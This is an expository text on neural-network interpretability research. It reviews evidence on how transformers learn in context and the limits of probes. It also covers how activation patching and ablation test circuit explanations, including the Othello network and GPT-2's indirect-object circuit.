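Von Oswald's group trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems with ten examples each. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent. The underlying algorithms could still differ, so the group also compared the trained weights with weights constructed to perform a gradient step. Doubling one product of weight matrices and halving another leaves the outputs unchanged, so they corrected for this before comparing. The two sets of weights approximately matched, and a layer using their average performed as well as either. On inputs beyond the training range, the trained layer and the gradient step had equally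 large errors. These results are strong evidence about the steps the layer carries out, which is Marr's algorithmic level.

However, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) proves that a single layer of linear attention can't do better than one gradient step on such problems, so successful training should produce a layer that takes that step. We can therefore infer little from the result about networks that can implement a wider range of algorithms.

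Networks with five layers did better than five steps of plain gradient descent. Their behaviour matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step, once the researchers had tuned two numbers per layer. Berg and Gigerenzer's complaint about adding parameters until a formula fits could apply to these ten numbers, although GD++ also matched the networks on inputs outside the training range. But in these networks, averaging the trained and constructed weights made performance worse, so the evidence that they run GD++ is mainly behavioural.

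Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that transformers can implement steps of both gradient descent and exact ridge regression. They then trained networks of different depths, with ordinary attention, on problems with eight numbers per input. The predictions of one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Prompts with fewer than eight examples were the most informative, because many values of the weight vector w then fit perfectly. Least squares conventionally chooses the smallest of these, and the deeper networks' predictions agreed with that choice.

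Akyürek and colleagues place these comparisons at Marr's computational level. The comparisons show what the networks compute but not which algorithm they use, since several algorithms give the least-squares answer. The group also used probes to read an estimate of w from the later layers, but being able to read the estimate doesn't show that the network uses it.

### Comparing the layers with the steps of an algorithm

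Algorithms with the same final answer may approach it at different speeds. With single numbers, least squares sets w to the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². Iterative Newton's method avoids the division by repeatedly improving a guess m at 1/(sum of x²), replacing m with 2m − m² × (sum of x²). For the examples (1, 2) and (1, 2), starting from m = 0.2, it gives the same series of predictions as gradient descent but skips more and more of them:

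| Prediction for the query | Gradient steps | Newton iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.84 | 2 | 1 |
| 5.22 | 4 | 2 |
| 5.90 | 8 | 3 |
| 5.998 | 16 | 4 |

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, looked for this difference in a 12-layer transformer. They fitted a separate output stage to each layer to measure how well its activations could be used to make the prediction. Between layers 3 and 9, each extra layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the same layers, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of its steps. The researchers then made the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, which greatly slows gradient descent. Gradient descent now needed 2,000 steps, while the transformer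 still performed like Newton's method after 21 iterations, as it had before.

This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer in these networks, but weaker evidence for Newton's method, because another fast algorithm, BFGS, matched the layers in a similar way. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. GD++ also corrects for curvature, so part of the disagreement is over which methods count as gradient descent.

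They also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations. Their construction needs 12 layers for four iterations, but the trained 12-layer network's predictions matched the results of 21 iterations. The network must therefore be doing something other than what the proof describes.

Another test is to give the model problems that differ from those in training. If every y in a prompt is ten times larger, gradient descent, Newton's method and least squares all give predictions ten times larger. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer did much worse than gradient descent on targets from an unfamiliar distribution. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, likewise found that transformers failed on prompts unlike those in training.

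Such failures show that the network has at best an approximation suited to its training distribution. They don't prove that it runs an entirely different algorithm, since the formula program for adding whole numbers also fails once the numbers get too large for the computer. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) treats Hill and colleagues' result as a counterexample to the common inference that a network which does well at in-context regression must have learned a general procedure.

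Training the same network design several times may not produce the same algorithm. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, designed a two-layer transformer that computes least squares directly. It does the division with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales activations by how spread out they are. Hagiwara then trained ten networks of this design, with different data and starting weights, and measured how closely the rescaling in the second layer tracked the division that least squares requires. The correlation was above 0.9 in only two of them. One of these had an average squared error of 0.00072, but a network with a correlation of only 0.10 had almost the same error, 0.00074.

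Hagiwara examined the first of these more closely. When all but one of its output weights were set to zero, the network still gave nearly, but not exactly, the least-squares answer, so it must also have some other way of improving the fit. The low correlations in the other networks mean that a mechanism found in one network can't be assumed in another with the same design and accuracy. They don't show what those networks do instead, and those networks may perform the division in another place.

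### What about models trained on text?

All these networks were trained on regression problems laid out as examples followed by a query. Language models are trained on text, and the examples in their prompts may be film reviews or translations. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes the hypothesis that some set of weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent on a given task from the hypothesis that ordinary language training produces such weights. A construction proves the first hypothesis but leaves the second open, so it is a how-possibly explanation of in-context learning in language models.

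Shen and colleagues tested the second hypothesis mainly on LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. The researchers gave LLaMA eight examples of news stories labelled by topic, in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more with the order than those of copies trained on the same examples with either of two common variants of gradient descent that can be sensitive to order.

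This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent on the examples as given. The model could still be running gradient descent on its internal representations of them, because an example's representation can depend on its position and on what came before it.

The group also trained copies of LLaMA on the examples by gradient descent and compared their ten most likely tokens with those from in-context learning. The two sets of tokens overlapped less than the in-context sets did with one another when the examples were reordered. This is good evidence against a claim by Dai and colleagues in 2022 that in-context learning amounts to implicit training of the model. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on some small model encoded within LLaMA, because the researchers tried updating a few plausible sets of weights but could not search them all.

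Their remaining argument is that the 2022 construction needs weight matrices that are almost entirely zeros, and LLaMA's are not. This argument is weaker, because a network that represented the same inputs in different coordinates could do the same calculation without those zeros.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

A rival account describes in-context learning as Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each task it might face, raises the probability of tasks that fit the examples, and averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. This account can be compatible with the others. In regression with noise, if the hidden w follows a bell curve centred on zero, the best Bayesian prediction is ridge regression, with λ equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of w. Akyürek's group varied both variances and found that the best-fitting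 λ changed according to this formula. A network could therefore be Bayesian at the computational level and use a Newton-like method at the algorithmic level. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) tries to connect the two descriptions with a theory in which inference proceeds layer by layer, but the theory doesn't cover ordinary attention.

Researchers can easily make a Bayesian model fit by choosing its starting probabilities after seeing the results. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, avoided this by testing the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy whatever its starting probabilities, as long as the order of the data doesn't matter. The property is that a learner's predictions don't change, on average, when it adds data it has generated itself.

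Suppose a Bayesian learner considers every bias of a coin equally likely and sees one head. The probability of another head is 2/3. After a second head it would be 3/4, and after a tail 1/2. If the learner invents the second toss using its own probabilities, its average prediction for the third is still 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. A learner that jumped to 0.9 after inventing a head, but still predicted 1/2 after a tail, would average 0.77 and so become more confident without new evidence.

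Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 simulated coin tosses and had them generate more. Most models roughly satisfied the property over the next 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, the models violated it more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly violated it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it on a list of patients' symptoms and diagnoses written in words.

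The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their results are good evidence against Bayesian inference that ignores the order of the data. But training on web text might produce a prior that favours trends in lists of numbers, and Bayesian inference with that prior could also fail the test. The test measures only behaviour, so it can rule out a kind of computation without showing what the network does instead.

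Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used a Bayesian model to make much better predictions about small transformers they had trained themselves. In one task, each sequence consists of balls drawn from one of a fixed number of urns. The researchers define two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes the urn was used in training, while the generalising predictor allows for any urn. For example, training might use only two urns, with 20 and 80 per cent red balls. If a new sequence then has 60 red balls out of 100, the memorising predictor gives an 80 per cent chance that the next ball is red, and the generalising predictor gives about 60 per cent.

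Their model predicts that the transformer's output will be a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. The weight depends on how much better memorising fits the training data and how much more complex it is. Fit matters more as training goes on. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. After fitting three numbers to part of the results, they could predict the transformers' outputs throughout training without using the transformers' internal weights. In linear regression, the average R² was 0.97. The model also correctly predicted that, with more tasks, transformers would take disproportionately longer to go from generalising to memorising.

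Wurgaft and colleagues believe that their model's predictive power "corroborates its faithfulness". It supports a claim at the computational level, about what the transformers compute and why training favours it. But a network could produce these outputs without containing two predictors or averaging them, just as the simulated catcher obeyed the fielders' rules without measuring any angles. To support averaging as an account of how the network works, researchers would need to find the two predictions among the activations and show that changing one shifts the output by the expected amount.

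## What does it show that a probe can read something off a network?

Researchers usually train a probe to find a quantity among a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about the quantity. But the network may not use this information, just as the loop program did not use the 101 left in its counter. Without further checks, an accurate probe may not even show that training the network put the information there.

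### How a probe works

Researchers run a network on inputs whose labels they know, such as words marked as nouns or verbs, and record the activations at one layer. A linear probe gives each possible label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and turns the scores into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(Wh + c).

Here h is the list of activations, W holds a row of weights for each label, and c holds the constants. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities add up to 1. Training the probe adjusts only W and c to make the correct labels more probable. The probe's accuracy is the share of labels it gets right on inputs held back from training.

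A probe can read a value off a network even when the network's output doesn't depend on that value. Suppose a tiny network has two activations, a and b, each of which is 1 or −1 depending on the input, and its output is 3a. A probe for b can score "b is positive" as 2b and "b is negative" as −2b. When b is 1, the scores are 2 and −2, which gives "b is positive" a probability of 0.98. The probe is right on every input, but changing b from 1 to −1 doesn't change the output, which depends only on a.

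The same network shows why the form of the information matters. The activations determine whether a and b are equal, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. A nonlinear probe, which has its own layer of units, can get all four right, but then the probe makes the comparison instead of the network. If the network had a third activation equal to a × b, a linear probe could read the answer directly.

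Saying that information is present is therefore a weaker claim than saying that it is easy to read. Researchers care about the stronger claim because units in the next layer also start by computing a weighted sum, so they could pick up whatever a linear probe can. Neither claim implies that the network uses the information, as b shows.

### Comparing the probe with one trained on random labels

Saying only that information is present in a network's activations is a very weak claim. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. They wanted to know how much of a probe's success came from what the probe itself had learned.

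Hewitt and Liang's main test used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and probes that labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. They call the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels its selectivity.

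| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was no better than the linear one at the real task but far better at memorising, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. The comparison also complicates claims about where a network stores information. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but their selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). The higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to tell apart in the first layer.

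Critics doubted that random labels make a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task only memorises the labels, so the task doesn't resemble language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the random task it always has the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained model, so the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Selectivity can warn that a probe is too powerful, but it doesn't measure how much of the probe's accuracy is due to the network.

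### Information that a network doesn't need

A selective probe could still be reading something like b. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed for tense. For one network design, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate on networks trained only on the past tense and 82.9 per cent accurate on networks trained on a mixture of tenses. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

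Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which others had trained on different text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, which is still better than guessing. Accuracy was again about the same whether or not tense could have helped the networks with their task.

They also built an artificial task in which two strings of letters match if they begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, which didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity can retain information that its task doesn't require.

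In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a network uses a property by deleting the property and seeing whether the network did worse. They studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for the property, then removed the part of the activations that lay along the directions the probe used. They trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. In the tiny network above, one round for b turns (a, b) into (a, 0), and the output is still 3a.

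Removing any directions from BERT's activations may harm its predictions, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT could see the word it had to predict in these tests, and it was right about 94 per cent of the time with its activations intact.

| Property | Accuracy of the probe | BERT without the property | BERT without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
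| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing the part of speech reduced BERT's accuracy far more than removing random directions did. Accuracy recovered when the researchers supplied the part of speech again and retrained the prediction step, so BERT's predictions seem to depend on this information. A probe finds phrase boundaries easily, but BERT did no worse without them. However, the researchers removed them just before the final prediction, and BERT may already have used them in earlier layers.

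Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but their evidence for this is weaker. Deleting information about these relations meant removing 738 directions, and removing that many random directions was almost as harmful. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy to 4.7 per cent.

The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also remove other properties that tend to occur with the one in question. But it does distinguish properties the network uses from those that are merely present in it. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much damage removing the property did, though six is a small number to generalise from.

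### A network that plays Othello

The best-known attempt to go beyond reading a representation and show that the network uses it involves the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the board, but you have to follow the captures to know which discs are black.

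Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the data described the board or the rules. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy made illegal predictions 0.02 per cent of the time.

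They then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7 per cent in the best layer, against about 26 per cent on the untrained network. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions, a nonlinear probe may itself have worked out the state of the board.

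Li and colleagues answered this worry by editing the activations. They chose a square with, say, a white disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to black. They did this in the middle layer and each later one, because the later layers would otherwise have restored information about the original board. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network's predictions against the same board. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59, so those predictions can't have come from similar games the network had memorised.

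A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler reading of the same network. They relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. The best results from any layer were:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
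| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The first probe failed for the same reason that a linear probe can't tell whether a and b are equal. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. The nonlinear probe had to combine these two pieces of information to recover the colour, so it did part of the computation itself. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researchers chose the wrong labels.

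The simpler reading also led to a simpler edit, in which Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activations in each layer, pointing in the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square. This left 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc. Li's group had searched for a change in the activations that would satisfy the probe, and such a search might alter other things too. Adding one known vector is less open to that objection.

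Together these results make a strong case that the network represents the board and that its predictions depend on this representation. They don't show how the network computes the board. A person would update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer can't do this for a whole game, since it would need about 60 layers, one for each move.

The network may work out the state of the board partly by applying many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that Lin and colleagues discovered in 2024. If a disc has just been played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often correct but not always, because the move captures B4 and C4 only if another of the opponent's discs lies beyond them. The unit's rule also applies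 only to those squares, whereas the rules of Othello are the same everywhere on the board. Based on such findings, some researchers argue that the network has no general procedure for working out captures and instead adds up many rough rules whose errors mostly cancel.

Singh and colleagues looked for more of these rules automatically. In layer 5, rules with at most four conditions explained over 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units. They then switched off the units whose rules matched a particular pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the probability of that move fell by 0.062 when the pattern was present, and by 0.031 when a different pattern made the move legal. So the rules affect predictions roughly as they should, but the network still predicted most of these moves. The researchers infer that it also has other mechanisms,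 and cite work on circuits that track captures without such rules.

Local rules are compatible with a represented board, because the rules would be the steps that produce the board and the probe reads the result. They do count against the idea that the network computes the board by one general method, which an accurate probe can easily suggest. The network also doesn't have to compute the complete board before every prediction. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the represented board still changed the predictions in late positions, so the network may use both the board and some shortcut.

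The Othello network also helps to explain why networks represent things they don't seem to need. Many squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced why training produces representations of these squares. They found no clear effect from predicting the next move, but measurable effects from two other causes. Later predictions can draw on the activations at this position through attention, and the network applies the same weights at every position, including those where the square does matter. Information that makes no difference to the next prediction may therefore still be useful later, and a test of use that measures only effects on the next prediction would miss this.

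### Findings from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. They took BERT, replaced all its weights with random numbers, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe could still predict better than chance whether a review was favourable. This is partly because a random network gives different activations for different words, so a probe can learn which activations go with "dreadful". The information came from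 the text, and enough of it remained in the activations for the probe to use.

The problem extends to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for concepts without choosing labels in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large set. Researchers hope that each vector, or feature, stands for something a person would recognise. To check, they give a language model passages in which a feature is active and have it describe the feature. They then test whether a model can use that description to predict which words activate the feature.

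*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared, so that two occurrences of the word no longer gave the network the same input.

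Features in a random network tend to respond to one particular word or a few, so a description such as "the word Tuesday" can be perfectly accurate. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the usual scores don't measure that range. The result discredits those scores as evidence of learned concepts, but it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. Heap and colleagues cite a study in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones.

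Méloux and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any such method. Researchers should apply the method to many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (1 + number of copies).

With 20 copies, p is 1/21, or 0.048, if none of them matches the real network, and 2/21, or 0.095, if one does. The second value is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

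They tried this on three kinds of published finding. Probes that classified reviews as favourable or unfavourable clearly beat guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only on the middle layers. Probes for the locations of places did better on the last layers of a small Pythia model than on copies that kept its word vectors but had random weights elsewhere. BERT may still have learned something about opinions, because its advantage over the random copies on reviews grew in the later layers, and a test with only 20 copies can easily miss a real difference.

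Passing this test shows that training made a difference, which the probe's accuracy alone can't show, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information. A probe for phrase boundaries in BERT could pass even if the information it reads makes no difference to the word BERT predicts.

A comparison with random weights also tests only one alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate a language model's successful internal states from its failed ones. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained comparison probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their comparison probes, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other,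 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This rules out position as the whole explanation, which a comparison with random weights might not have done.

Méloux and colleagues regard ruling out random networks as "a very low bar". They see identifiability as the deeper problem, because the evidence researchers collect often fits several incompatible explanations. They propose that researchers treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network and state in advance which questions it has to answer. One such question could be what the network would do if someone changed a particular activation, and researchers can't answer that from a probe's accuracy.

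## How does changing a network's internal states test an explanation?

An explanation of how a network works implies what should happen when someone changes its activations, just as each theory of catching implied where a fielder would run when the ball left its arc. Researchers can therefore test the explanation by making the change and checking the result, as they did when they edited the Othello network. Most such tests use activation patching or ablation.

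### Patching and ablation

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate activation patching with a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but put the stored activation in place of that component's own.
3. See whether the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome".

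If changing a component's internal state turns the network's answer from "Rome" into "Paris", the component matters for this task. The same thing would happen whether the component holds the city or the name of the landmark, which later layers then use to look up the city.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with an uninformative value. The value can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its activation on an unrelated input. Suppose a component outputs 10 for one name and 12 for another, and later layers work properly only when they receive something near 11. Setting the output to 11 removes the information about which name appeared. Setting it to zero also disrupts the later layers, so the network may fail for a reason unrelated to names.

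### Does the network respond as the algorithm would?

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses patching to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to a part of the network, and changing the variable affects the algorithm in the same way that changing the part affects the network. To check this, researchers swap an activation in the network, swap the matching variable in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs. These swaps are called interchange interventions.

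Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. It might add x and y first and then z, or add y and z first and then x. Both algorithms return 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3). A researcher suspects that a location L in the network holds the intermediate sum, so she runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 9), and copies the activation at L into the run on (1, 2, 3). If L holds x + y, the copied value is 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the base input's z, 3, to return 12. If L holds y + z, the copied value is 5 + 9 = 14, and the network adds the base input's x, 1, to return 15.

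The choice of source matters a great deal:

| What L holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. While the network processes (1, 2, 3), they replace an internal state thought to hold x + y with the same state from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the state does hold x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But the output would also be 12 if the state held x + z or y + z, so this test can't show which two numbers the network adds first. If the second run uses (4, 5, 9) instead, an output of 12 favours x + y, but an output of 15 could mean the state holds either x + z or y + z.

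Interchange intervention accuracy summarises many swaps:

IIA = (number of swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's output) / (number of swaps tried).

If base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the score reduces to ordinary accuracy, according to *Causal Abstraction* (2023). A high score is therefore informative only if rival explanations predict different outputs after the swaps. Researchers usually estimate the score from randomly sampled inputs, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), and more than one explanation may achieve a perfect score.

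A network may also spread a variable over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search for such cases. It uses gradient descent to find directions in the activations, meaning weighted combinations of units, that give the highest score when swapped. Because the search selects directions for their high scores, researchers need to test them on inputs the search did not use.

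Geiger and colleagues applied interchange interventions to networks that judge whether one complicated sentence follows from another. A BERT-based network with 88 per cent accuracy partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. A simpler network with 46 per cent accuracy showed no such match.

### A circuit for choosing a name

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's.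 A logit is a token's score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

The researchers concentrated on attention heads. Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has 12 heads, which carry out attention side by side and can each attend to different words. To trace the circuit back from the output, the researchers used path patching. This replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to some chosen later part of the network. They proposed that the main heads work in three steps:

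- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass on the position of its first appearance.
- S-inhibition heads bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the next group's attention to "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including two heads that make the right answer less likely. For some heads, there is evidence of what they do as well as evidence that they matter. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending entirely to a given name, that name was among the five most likely outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

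They then tested the whole circuit in three ways. First, they tested its faithfulness by setting every attention head outside the circuit to its average output. The circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the logit difference.

Completeness is harder to achieve. Suppose a network contains two copies of the same mechanism, and either is enough. A circuit with only one copy would be perfectly faithful, but removing that copy from both the circuit and the network would stop the circuit from working while the network still worked. A complete circuit should therefore behave much like the network after any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. GPT-2's circuit did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. But when they searched for the sets that would separate the two most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

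Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a difference under some condition. Every head passed, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the two opposing heads, came within 0.1 of the network's 3.56, closer than the full circuit did. But it did much worse when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, so judging by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the less complete circuit. Neither circuit does the task by itself, because the researchers left the layers of ordinary units between the attention layers running. The network could not do the task when they knocked out all of these layers except the first.

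Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find inputs that make GPT-2 fail. If the network finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the network favoured the wrong name in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

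### How much of the score comes from the test?

The figure of 87 per cent depends on how the researchers removed the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways. Wang's group had described it as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller's group ablated only the connections outside the circuit, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network did. Scores were lower when the group replaced activations with those from other sentences instead of averages, and when it ablated at every position.

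The score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the network's. Suppose the logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1 for a network, and 3 and 2 for a circuit. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the score is 100 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matched GPT-2 on average but not on many individual sentences.

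Some of this variation arises because different ablations remove different information. Replacing a state with its average over sentences of the same form preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose which name. Replacing it with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever determines that the next word is a name. Miller and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks built from known programs. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on these networks, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

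Stating the ablation therefore removes some of the disagreement, but a circuit can still be right on average only because large errors cancel. One remedy is to count how often the circuit and the network choose the same token, as Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) do alongside the usual score in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. They also found that effects can cancel during the search for circuits. A method that sums effects over positions will discard a connection with an effect of 100 at one word and −100 at another, because the total is zero.

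### When removing a part misleads

An intervention can put a network into a state that it never normally enters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) cites the case of two units whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Setting both units to their average activations puts them at the centre of the circle, which no input produces, so the network's behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Patching avoids this problem for a single component by using an activation from a real input, but that activation may never occur together with the rest of the network's activations.

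When one part of a network is knocked out, others may also take over its work. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that do not normally move the name had begun to do so. The researchers identified eight of these backup heads and suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, produced them. Path patching had already shown that the name movers contribute most of the direct push towards the right name, so the small drop measures how well the network can do without them, not how much they normally contribute.

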